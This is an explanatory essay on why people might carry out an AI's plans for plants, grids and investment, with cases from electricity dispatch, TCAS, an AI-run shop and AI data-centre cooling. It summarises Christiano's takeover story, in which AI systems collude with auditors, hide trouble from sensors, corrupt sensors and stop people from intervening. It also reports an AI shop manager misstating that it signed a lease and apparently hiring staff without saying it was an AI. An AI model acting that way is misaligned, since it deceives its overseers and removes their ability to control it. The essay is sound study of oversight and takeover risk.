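# Why People Would Follow a Powerful AI That Directs Factories and Investment

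## From an AI's output to a physical act

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often describe a period in which AI systems plan factories, power plants and investments while people still sign the orders and do much of the physical work. During that period, an AI's output affects the physical world only when someone acts on it or connects it to a machine. Some of these systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their owners or users don't intend. Any harm they cause would then depend on the actions of investors, engineers, builders and plant staff, each of whom could in principle refuse.

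### A plant, from proposal to operation

Suppose an AI system proposes a new ammonia plant. Investors fund it, engineers approve the design, contractors build it and operators run it. Here, an operator is anyone who runs or supervises physical equipment and can carry out, change or refuse an instruction. The owner is the person or organisation that holds the equipment or the capital and decides how much authority the AI gets.

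The proposal stage already exists in rough form. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) of Delft University of Technology had AI agents turn a written brief for a natural-gas ammonia plant into a preliminary engineering package, with simulations, piping drawings, a layout, a hazard study and relief-valve calculations. The design sessions cost USD 224 in model fees. No independent engineer has reviewed the result. Making ammonia from natural gas is also well understood, so the case provides little evidence about whether agents could devise a new process.

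Schweidtmann also tested the automatic checks on the package by planting twelve faults in it, written by a separate AI session that could not see the checking rules. The checks identified four faults, reported only that something had changed for another five, and missed three. One of the five was a relief valve set to open above the design pressure of the vessel it protects, so it would stay shut as the pressure rose past that limit.

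The investor can refuse with the least loss, since nothing has been built yet, but sees only a market forecast, a cost estimate and an expected return. Even the cost estimate may be unreliable. When Schweidtmann asked an agent to raise the plant's capacity by 20 per cent, the agent updated the flows and costs, and the checks returned zero errors. But every pipe kept its old size, and the flow in 36 of them now exceeded their design velocities. The agent reported this and warned against trusting its cost figures, but an investor who read only the headline numbers would not find out.

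The engineer has both pressures on file and is trained to compare them. Schweidtmann's workflow also reserves approval for a responsible engineer, and current engineering codes assume that a person has taken responsibility for a design. The difficulty is time, since by one AI session's count, which no engineer has checked, the capacity change alone should have led to changes in 161 files. Schweidtmann also warns that engineers may trust the method too much and take a check that finds no errors to mean that the design is complete.

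A contractor gets drawings and purchase specifications for one part of the job, orders a relief valve with the pressure listed on the datasheet, and installs it correctly. Contractors can and do stop unsafe work, but if the listed pressure is wrong, the valve still looks fine on site. The operator later comes to know the running plant better than anyone and can shut it down. But a relief valve stays closed in normal operation, so the fault stays hidden until an emergency. By then the owner has spent the capital and loses money for every hour the plant is idle.

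All four could refuse, but only the engineer is well placed to know that they should. The contractor and the operator go ahead largely because the engineer signed. Real projects also have regulators, insurers and commissioning tests, which give more chances to catch a bad valve. Even so, a plan that satisfies the engineers will meet much less resistance afterwards.

### Advice, instruction and direct control

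How much effort refusal takes depends on the form in which the AI's output arrives.

When an AI only advises, a person still makes the decision. The German chemical company Evonik uses AI models this way at its Marl and Antwerp sites. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. A dashboard now recommends settings within seconds, and the operator decides whether to use them. At a working plant that distils 1-butene, a chemical raw material, measured steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 per cent. That is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may have contributed.

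An instruction tells a person what to do and is backed by a rule, a contract or a payment. RentAHuman, a website launched in early 2026, lets AI agents book and pay people for errands. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* reports that the site carried more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour, and that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer. It is unclear how much of this activity is AI giving orders. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* describes jobs that drew several applicants but were never done, and people who appeared to be setting up tasks themselves.

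Under direct control, an AI's output adjusts equipment without a person carrying it out. Evonik does not do this yet. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, however, the company is developing a way to send its models' results automatically to the plant control systems, so that people would no longer have to relay them.

An operator can refuse an AI's advice by ignoring it. An operator who ignores an instruction loses the fee, or perhaps the job. When the AI has direct control, the operator has to notice an action and step in to stop it. The wording on the screen does not determine which of these applies. A recommendation becomes an instruction when a manager requires staff to follow it, which is the owner's choice.

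### Trust, reliance and compliance

People may act on an AI's output for quite different reasons, and everyday speech tends to put them all down to trust.

Trust is a belief that a system will serve one's aims when one could be harmed if it does not. Even on a shift with nothing to adjust, an operator trusts the dashboard if they believe it will keep the product within specification.

Reliance means acting on an AI's output, whatever one believes about it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and note that someone who does not trust a system highly may still have to rely on it. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI answers little but relied on them a lot. They trusted human experts a lot and rated their knowledge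 higher, but relied on them little because social barriers kept them from asking. These interviews show that trust and reliance can diverge, but not how often they do so in a control room. People in industrial settings have their own reasons to rely on a system they do not highly trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system.

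Compliance means following an instruction because of a rule, a contract or pay, with or without trust. The person counting pigeons in Washington can do the job without having an opinion about the client.

Asking only whether people would trust a powerful AI is a mistake, because they could carry out its plans without believing that it means well. An investor might back an AI-planned ammonia plant for fear of missing a boom, a contractor might build it because the contract requires it, and an operator might run it by following the procedure manual.

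### The scenario behind the question

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who earlier ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, wrote a short story in 2021 in which this arrangement ends badly. Machine learning runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Automated finance systems invest based on complicated forecasts and on audits generated by other machine-learning systems. Solar farms and power plants go up very quickly, people make a lot of money, and for a while it all more or less makes sense to them. Eventually, nobody can explain why one robot design is better than another, or judge an investment that depends on odd predictions about the price of electricity. People judge by results instead, and they see that the account balance goes up and the products sell.

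Early failures include a financial adviser putting a client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory colluding with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results with no revenue behind them. Owners respond sensibly by penalising systems for any fraud that later comes to light and by adding sensors, audits, and audits of the auditors. This works, but it also trains the systems to keep any trouble off the record, and eventually the measurements become misleading. For a long time people could still shut the factories down, but doing so alone would leave them militarily irrelevant beside China, so they carry on. In the end, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors and stop anyone who tries to intervene.

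Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. In the story, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Of these differences, only society's competence makes the story more optimistic than his expectations. He thought an earlier, messier breakdown, with widespread fraud by AI systems, was also likely. He also found the pace a bit fast. The story takes about three years to go from a somewhat strange world to an unrecognisable one, and he guessed it would take three to thirty.

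In replies to readers, he said the story was much more pessimistic than his default view in another way, because it assumed that the dangerous plans would not look clearly bad to people even after someone had pointed out every catch. He expected events to become that hard to follow eventually, but thought AI systems would more likely have time to help with alignment first. An engineer at the ammonia plant who understands a warning about the valve can refuse to sign, but the right to refuse gives very little protection if no explanation could make the engineer understand the danger.

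In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) argued that the less people understand a domain, the more they will train and judge AI systems by outcomes, and say "let's just do what the AI said and see what happens". With a chemical plant, this means people have to build it before they have evidence of what will happen.

He did not treat ignorance as a fault in itself, pointing out that most people could not explain an Amazon warehouse but trust that somebody arranged it for a reason. With AI directing the work, no human anywhere would know the reason. When a listener objected, he agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. He called his conclusions speculative and put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely.

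In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano also explained why people might not take the work back after handing it over. They may have no comparably efficient alternative, and they may not be able to tell whether things are going badly. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever comes of them, and cannot work out whom to hold accountable. In his default picture, people do not push back very hard and there is no great confrontation.

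### People as the hands of the system

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide a possible surge in physical production into three stages: AI-directed human labour, then fully autonomous robot factories, then nanotechnology. In the first stage, which they try to quantify, workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches what they do and advises each one in real time. The AI also improves how factories run and coordinates large numbers of people on complicated projects. None of this needs better robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come early.

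Their estimate of the gain multiplies three factors. Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average and AI direction could bring most people near that level. Organisations become about three times as productive, which is roughly the lead top firms have over the average firm. The number of manual workers about doubles, as people whose desk work has lost its value move to physical jobs. The product is twelve, which they round to about ten.

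Davidson and Hadshar call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They acknowledge that the speed of the change will depend on human adaptability and regulation. Multiplying the two gains may also count some of the same advantage twice, if top firms lead partly because they employ the best workers. Doubling the number of workers will not double output unless they also have more machines and materials. The tenfold estimate also depends on workers following the AI's advice, and the gain would be smaller if some took their earpieces out.

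The same dependence limits what a harmful system could do. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, that AI systems could do without people only once they could repair their own power supply, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this. Until then, a system that killed everyone would also stop running.

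Estimates of how long AI will need humans differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty. Cotra then asked about a weaker milestone, an AI population kept running by a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras on their heads and take directions from an AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. He doubted that they would put up with it, and hoped they would not.

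Refusal matters more when the AI needs more workers. Tens of millions of people working in mines, in forests and on telephone poles would be hard to deceive or coerce all at once, and widespread refusal could stop the whole effort. If the AI needed only a few thousand workers and could pay them well, it would probably find them somewhere, even if everyone else refused. Lee's doubt also rests more on hope than on argument, and RentAHuman suggests that people will take orders from software for small, harmless jobs at a fair wage. Cotra herself warned that AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems need, and might even hold lasting control of the world while still depending on humans for physical work.

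Refusing a system that works well means giving up its benefits. Davidson and Hadshar expect cheap physical labour to make it possible to relieve hunger and disease and to give everyone the material comfort that only the richest have now. In Christiano's hopeful futures, people also have to trust AI systems, including good ones that keep bad ones in check. On a much smaller scale, an operator at Marl who rejected every recommendation would probably use more steam to produce the same amount of butene, and the plant would be no safer as long as the models were right.

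## Pay, contracts and binding instructions

The simplest reason to act on a machine's output is that a rule or contract requires it. Electricity grids have run this way for decades. A program calculates how much each power station should produce, and the staff produce that much, whatever they think of the program.

### Electricity dispatch

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the wholesale electricity market for the country's eastern and southern states. Supply has to match demand at every moment. Every five minutes, AEMO uses an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest way to share the load among hundreds of generating units within safe limits, because nobody could work this out by hand that often.

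The process starts with bids. A unit's owner offers electricity in price bands, for example 100 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-hour and another 50 at $90, and states physical limits such as how quickly the unit can change its output. AEMO adds a forecast of demand and a large set of equations for what the power lines can safely carry. In simplified form, the optimiser then makes the total cost

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

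as small as possible, where each x is the quantity it takes from a price band and each p is the price of that band. The quantities have to add up to demand. Exceeding the limit of a unit or a line adds a penalty to the cost, and the penalty is so large that the optimiser accepts it only when it has no other answer.

Say demand is 150 megawatts, plant A offers 100 at $30, and plant B offers 100 at $80. The optimiser takes all 100 from A and 50 from B, which costs $7,000 an hour. If the line out of A can carry only 70, A's target drops to 70, B's rises to 80, and the cost rises to $8,500. The staff at A see only a lower target, and they can act on it without knowing about the line.

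The real optimiser also schedules the services that keep the grid's frequency steady, and it solves both problems together. Under AEMO's *Dispatch* (2021), units then receive their targets electronically and, unless AEMO specifies another rate, must change their output at a constant rate to reach the target by the end of the interval. Large wind and solar farms get a ceiling, which applies only in intervals when AEMO switches on a flag. In other intervals, they can generate at any level.

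Some units take their targets through automatic generation control, which lets AEMO's system operate them remotely. Owners have a financial reason to accept this, because AEMO pays a unit for regulation (small, continuous corrections to the grid's frequency) only when the unit is under remote control.

AEMO's software compares each unit's measured output with its target and flags any that don't respond. When staff handle the case by hand, they phone the plant, ask for a reason and log the answer. If the equipment can't do what was bid, they ask for a new bid. A plant that neither follows its targets nor rebids within two intervals becomes officially "non-conforming". AEMO can then add a constraint that holds the unit at a level AEMO chooses. Breaking the constraint carries a penalty of 1,160 times the market's price cap, so the optimiser plans everything else around that level. The unit stays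 there until its owner reports that it can follow instructions again.

AEMO never asks whether the staff believe the target is right. They can object only by reporting a fault or a limit, or by changing the bid. An owner who thinks the price is too low has to refuse in advance by bidding higher.

This makes the arrangement gentler than it sounds, because a unit's target mostly matches what its owner has already offered to do. The optimiser is also a poor stand-in for a misaligned AI, because people wrote its objective and published the rules, and an owner can compare a target with the bid behind it. AEMO flags intervals in which prices or flows between regions jump past set thresholds. It can revise the prices if an input was manifestly wrong, but by then the generators have already followed their targets.

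The staff may well trust AEMO too, but the procedure would work the same way if they didn't, as long as their employer wanted to stay in the market. The written procedure doesn't show how often plants miss their targets.

### The Überlingen collision

Pilots have a plainer rule, and they often don't fully follow it. Most large aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS warns of traffic about 48 seconds before that point and issues an order to manoeuvre, called a resolution advisory, at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The designers assumed that pilots would respond within about five seconds, without asking air traffic control first.

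Pilots must now obey these alerts immediately, even against a controller's instructions, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) by FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator. The rule was less clear in 2002.

On the night of 1 July that year, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace alone and kept having to go to a second screen ten feet away to deal with an unexpected arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the telephones. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and called Zurich three times without getting through.

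*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reconstructs the last minute before the two aircraft collided. At 21:34:49 UTC, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed this out, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the instruction, then told the crew there was traffic on their right, although the Boeing was on their left. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. They reported their descent by radio, but the controller was busy at the other screen. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the alerts, and all 71 people on board died.

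Both crews did what they were trained to do. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which could be read as giving the controller priority. The manual of the Boeing's airline clearly told pilots to follow TCAS alerts. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, listed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS as immediate causes. The deeper causes it listed included incomplete and partly contradictory regulations, and the fact that the controller's employer had for years tolerated having a single controller work at night.

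A near-collision in January 2001 had already shown this danger. A Japan Air Lines 747 with 427 people aboard followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend, despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, in response to its own TCAS alert. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's last-second dive seriously injured nine people.

The Tupolev's commander was also following an instruction, but from a human controller. Binding instructions from a machine therefore need a second rule for which instruction to follow when another authority disagrees. Three months after the collision, the BFU asked the international aviation body to require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller.

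### How often pilots follow the alerts

Giving TCAS priority left open how well pilots would follow it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, collected radar data from twelve months of flights over the busiest part of Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports only one alert for every 6,567 flight hours. A later, fuller version of the study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), covers 1,176 first alerts that lasted at least eight seconds.

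By a strict standard, pilots had followed 38 per cent of the alerts that could be assessed from radar data eight seconds into the alert, and had flown in the opposite direction in about a third. Among alerts that lasted at least twelve seconds, pilots had followed 55 per cent by that point. Most of the increase is probably because the aircraft had more time to reach the required speed.

The finding that a third went the wrong way is much weaker than it looks. An aircraft might be climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off. A pilot who reacts in the expected five seconds, then changes vertical speed at the expected quarter of g, will have slowed the climb by only about 1,450 feet per minute by the eighth second. The aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, which the strict method can count as flying in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski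 therefore added a second method, which allows for reaction time and limited acceleration, and counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

| Response | Strict method, 8 s | Strict method, 12 s | Second method, 8 s | Second method, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | no such category | no such category | 9% | 6% |
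| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may over-count opposite responses, but they want data from the aircraft themselves to confirm it. IATA, the airlines' association, now recommends the second method and planned to add it to its data dashboard for airlines in 2025. So 1 per cent is a better estimate of opposite responses than 34 per cent, though IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers, repeated the older figure.

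Even by the second method, pilots failed to follow nearly half the alerts correctly. In most of those cases, they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too little. They followed orders to climb or descend less often than orders to level off. At eight seconds, they had followed about a quarter of the climb and descend orders by the strict method and just under a third by the second.

The radar study did not look into why pilots failed to follow alerts, but a 2017 Eurocontrol survey did. *TCAS RA Survey* summarises its 3,800 voluntary responses. Pilots reported not following about 11 per cent of alerts. In 45 per cent of those cases, the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it, which the rules do not accept as an excuse. In another 15 per cent, the alert ended before anyone could respond. The gap between the 11 per cent that pilots reported and the nearly half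 found in the radar study may mean that many pilots think they followed an alert when radar data would show a weak response. Seeing the other aircraft does not explain all the poor responses, because pilots are more likely to see it at low altitude and the radar study found poor responses at high altitude too.

False alarms may also explain why pilots don't always follow TCAS alerts correctly. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites an earlier study in which 64 per cent of responses were in the right direction but too slow or gentle, and 23 per cent were in the opposite direction. It argues that frequent false alarms make such behaviour a predictable choice for pilots. Many European alerts must look false to pilots. About two-thirds are orders to level off, which TCAS often issues because two aircraft are approaching neighbouring altitudes fast,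 even though the controller has separated them correctly and both crews were about to level off.

Trust still matters when there is a rule. A pilot who has levelled off safely a thousand times has some reason to doubt the alert, and the rule does not remove that doubt. The investigators of the Überlingen collision seem to have understood this, since they later recommended training to give crews confidence in the system as well as clearer rules.

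Compliance should be easier in dispatch than in the cockpit. Dispatch targets arrive every five minutes, software compares each one with measured output, and somebody phones if the numbers don't match. A pilot may go years without a collision alert, then has a few seconds to act, usually with no one checking until later. When people follow instructions badly, owners have an argument for direct control. In aviation, one remedy is to automate the manoeuvre. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes functions that prevent some alerts and let the autopilot respond to others, and IFATCA advises pilots whose aircraft have the automatic version to leave the autopilot connected and watch it closely.

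### A shop and a café with an AI manager

Dispatch programs and TCAS each do one narrow job. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies AI safety, has tried giving an AI the general authority of a manager. Its shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026 with an agent named Luna in charge. Luna runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Claw Times, Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and no instructions on what to sell. Luna chose books, candles, prints and games.

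Luna also hired two full-time staff. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent at the company's café in Stockholm advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without a person stepping in. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson describes having no human "decision-makers".

Andon Labs, not its AI agent Luna, legally employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their wages, so their pay does not depend on whether the agent's business succeeds. The company's founders also signed the three-year lease, though Luna claimed to have signed it. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports this error and others. Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it doesn't, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after having trouble with a menu of countries.

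Despite these mistakes, Luna exercised real authority over staff. It watches them through the security cameras, and after seeing one on a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the phone rules in the employee handbook. Petersson called this "dystopian", though his company had given Luna the cameras and the handbook.

The dismissal in August 2026 is the clearest case of people stepping in. One worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but then forgot it, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026) reports that Luna recommended parting ways only after Andon Labs prompted it to find the policy and reconsider whether the worker was still a good fit. Asking that question partly suggested the answer. The headlines disagree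 about whether the AI fired someone or recommended it, but "recommended" is more accurate because Andon Labs is the employer.

People reviewed the dismissal, and the founders signed the lease in their own names. Luna seems to have chosen the stock and set the phone rule with much less review, and the café's agent got as far as making job offers on its own. That division makes sense for an experiment, but it means the shop offers little evidence about how workers would treat an AI whose orders weren't backed by a company.

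### Workers who do not know

Claw Times also reports that Luna hired its two employees without telling them it was an AI. Claw Times is a weak source for such an important claim. If the claim is true, the two accepted their jobs without considering whether to work for an AI, and any trust they had was in an employer they presumably took to be human.

The workers can't have remained ignorant for long, because customers in the shop pick up a corded phone to talk to the AI. By then, though, they had taken the job and would have had to give up a guaranteed wage to leave. If they had been told before the offer, they could have refused it and lost almost nothing.

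Remote work could hide the AI's role for much longer. Someone who gets drawings and payment from what looks like an ordinary engineering firm would have no reason to ask who planned the job. Many people already work for companies whose managers they have never met, and they rely on the contract and on being paid. If a misaligned system could hide behind a real company, its workers would rely on the same things, and it would not have to persuade anyone that AI was safe. It would still need people to open the bank account and sign the lease, and they would be more likely to find out.

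### Experiments in warehouses

Two field experiments at the Chinese company Alibaba, published in 2022 and older than today's AI agents, measured how workers respond to instructions from software. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied packers who received on-screen instructions on which items to put in which box, and in what order. The packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and a better solution. In other cases the instructions were too awkward to carry out, or the packers preferred not to follow them. On the whole, departures made packing slower.

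The researchers then trained a model to predict when a packer would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, this reduced switching from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent of the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5 per cent. A planner can therefore get more compliance by learning which orders people resist and not giving those orders. The technique produced better instructions here, but it would also help a system find the version of a harmful plan that staff were least likely to question.

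*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a fifteen-day warehouse experiment on whether it matters who seems to be giving the orders. Half the workers got their lists of products to collect from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half got theirs from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups. Workers who got their lists from the machine rated their assignments as fairer, by about one standard deviation, and collected products roughly 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently.

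Both groups had to do the work, so the difference lies in how hard they tried. A contract gets workers to collect the items on a list, but their beliefs about where the list came from still affect how fast they do it. Those beliefs can favour machines, since people who suspect a supervisor of favouritism may prefer software, at least for a job as harmless as fetching products from shelves.

### Where the authority comes from

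Pay and rules can explain a great deal of obedience to machines, but they can't explain why a machine's output is binding. It is binding because people decided it should be. Australia's electricity rules oblige generators to follow the dispatch targets, aviation authorities made TCAS alerts mandatory, and Andon Labs put Luna in charge of employees on its own payroll. If Andon Labs announced that Luna's messages were only suggestions, the phone rule would no longer be binding.

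To direct the ammonia plant, a powerful AI would need the owner to adopt its output as company policy. Most of the staff would then be bound by their contracts to follow it. The owner might give the system that authority only because it has been right so far, and the decision would commit hundreds of people who never made that judgement themselves. The owner can also withdraw the authority with one decision, which is much easier than persuading hundreds of people one by one to stop.

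None of these cases shows what staff do with an order they recognise as harmful. The nearest evidence comes from the pilots who broke a binding rule by disregarding an alert that conflicted with what they saw of the other aircraft. Some of them were probably wrong, since it is easy to mistake one distant aircraft for another. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, would make people more likely to comply. A pilot can at least look out of the window, but a contractor who installs a relief valve at the pressure listed on the datasheet has nothing comparable to check, and is paid to follow the datasheet.

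## How good results turn advice into control

An owner often makes a machine's output binding only after people have followed it as advice for a while and found that it worked. This happened at Google's data centres, and the company published accounts of both the advisory stage and the handover to direct control.

### Google's cooling systems

Computers in a data centre turn their electricity into heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove it. The best settings for this equipment depend on the weather, the computing load and each other, so engineers can't write a rule for every situation. Google began applying machine learning to the problem in about 2014, and researchers from its AI laboratory, DeepMind, later joined the work.

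*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the team trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the team could rule out settings that would push the equipment past its limits. At a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent and the energy used for everything except the computers, including cooling, by 15 per cent.

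At this stage, operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. They learned from some of the advice, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators said carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, so the push for direct control came partly from the people who checked the AI's advice.

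The system that followed sends sensor readings to Google's cloud every five minutes. Neural networks there predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain or that would break the operators' safety limits, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a second set of limits before adjusting the equipment. Operators can switch from AI control back to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

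A reading every five minutes means 288 decisions a day. Nobody could give each one much thought, so the operators' job changed from approving actions to setting limits and watching.

Over nine months, the improvement grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent, measured as energy used per unit of cooling, compared with past performance. The 40 per cent reported in 2016 was measured differently, so these figures don't show that direct control saved more energy than advice. The clearest gain was in labour. Gamble and Gao gave up some savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen as the technology matured.

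One of the operators, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he said. Someone who has watched a system improve for months has a reasonable argument for loosening its limits, and may start to see those limits as the main obstacle to further savings.

### What happened next

Google has published much less about its own sites since then. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting equipment in Google's data centres, and that Google had begun offering a similar service to cloud customers. Google gives its average PUE for 2025 as 1.09, or nine units of overhead energy for every hundred its computers use, but does not say how much AI cooling contributed to that figure. *A Survey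 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, because no public primary source establishes that it is.

A similar method has a better public test. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats, restaurants and a clinic, run with Trane, which provides building-management systems. Control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's existing rule-based controller, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Over three months at each site, the cooling systems used less energy under the AI, by 9 per cent at the campus and 13 per cent at the complex. Trane's controller had been tuned beforehand, which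 gave the AI a stronger baseline to beat and makes the result more convincing than a before-and-after figure.

The trials also showed how much work it takes to set limits. The system had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on conditions such as temperatures and flows. Building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the system with no permitted action. In other cases, the researchers noticed the old controller doing things they had forbidden the AI to do, and worked with Trane to relax those limits.

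Another reason to give the AI control was to get better training data. The old controller had nearly always made the same choices, so models trained on its history learned to ignore the effects of their own actions. One remedy was to train only on data from periods when the AI had been in charge and had tried a wider range of settings. People could have produced the same data by following the AI's advice, but they could hardly have done so every five minutes for months. An owner may therefore have to give an AI control to get the data that would improve its advice.

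Some of the engineers behind this work have taken it to other companies. Phaidra, founded in 2019 by former Google, DeepMind and Trane staff, sells AI agents for running data centres, and it offers both control and advice. In March 2026, it announced AI-run liquid cooling with the cloud company CoreWeave and the data-centre developer Applied Digital. In its September announcement with Aligned Data Centers, it promised insights for operations teams.

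### The Fadhili gas plant

A bad setting can be dangerous at a gas plant, while in an office building it may just make people uncomfortable. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has nevertheless put AI agents in direct control of part of its Fadhili gas plant, in a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Such units typically wash the gas with amine, a chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and then use steam to clean the amine for reuse. Too little steam can leave the gas impure, and too much wastes energy.

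Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that built the agents, first made a simulator of the plant and trained them in it. Its engineers assessed the agents' reliability before connecting them to the plant, since a simulator can only test the situations it reproduces. They then introduced the agents section by section, in three phases, until the agents controlled the unit's core process.

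The agents work through the plant's existing control system and its safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the plant's interlocks, simple devices or programs that block unsafe actions regardless of other systems' commands, stayed intact. An agent can still choose a wasteful setting, but an interlock should stop it from crossing a limit that the plant's engineers have already identified as dangerous.

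In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent. Yokogawa also reported a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions by operators. These are the companies' own figures, from an announcement that did not explain how they made the comparison, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Fewer manual interventions benefit the owner, but they also give operators less practice at running the unit themselves, which could matter if they have to take back control.

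As far as the announcement shows, Fadhili's owner gave the agents direct control without first running them as advisers. Tests in the simulator and the early phases on the live plant served the same purpose as the advisory stage at Google.

### Caution among plant operators and utilities

Most operators elsewhere have not gone this far. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre companies, surveys the industry every year. In the latest edition, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 600 owners and operators which decisions they would leave to an AI system adequately trained on historical data.

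| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predicting maintenance needs | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

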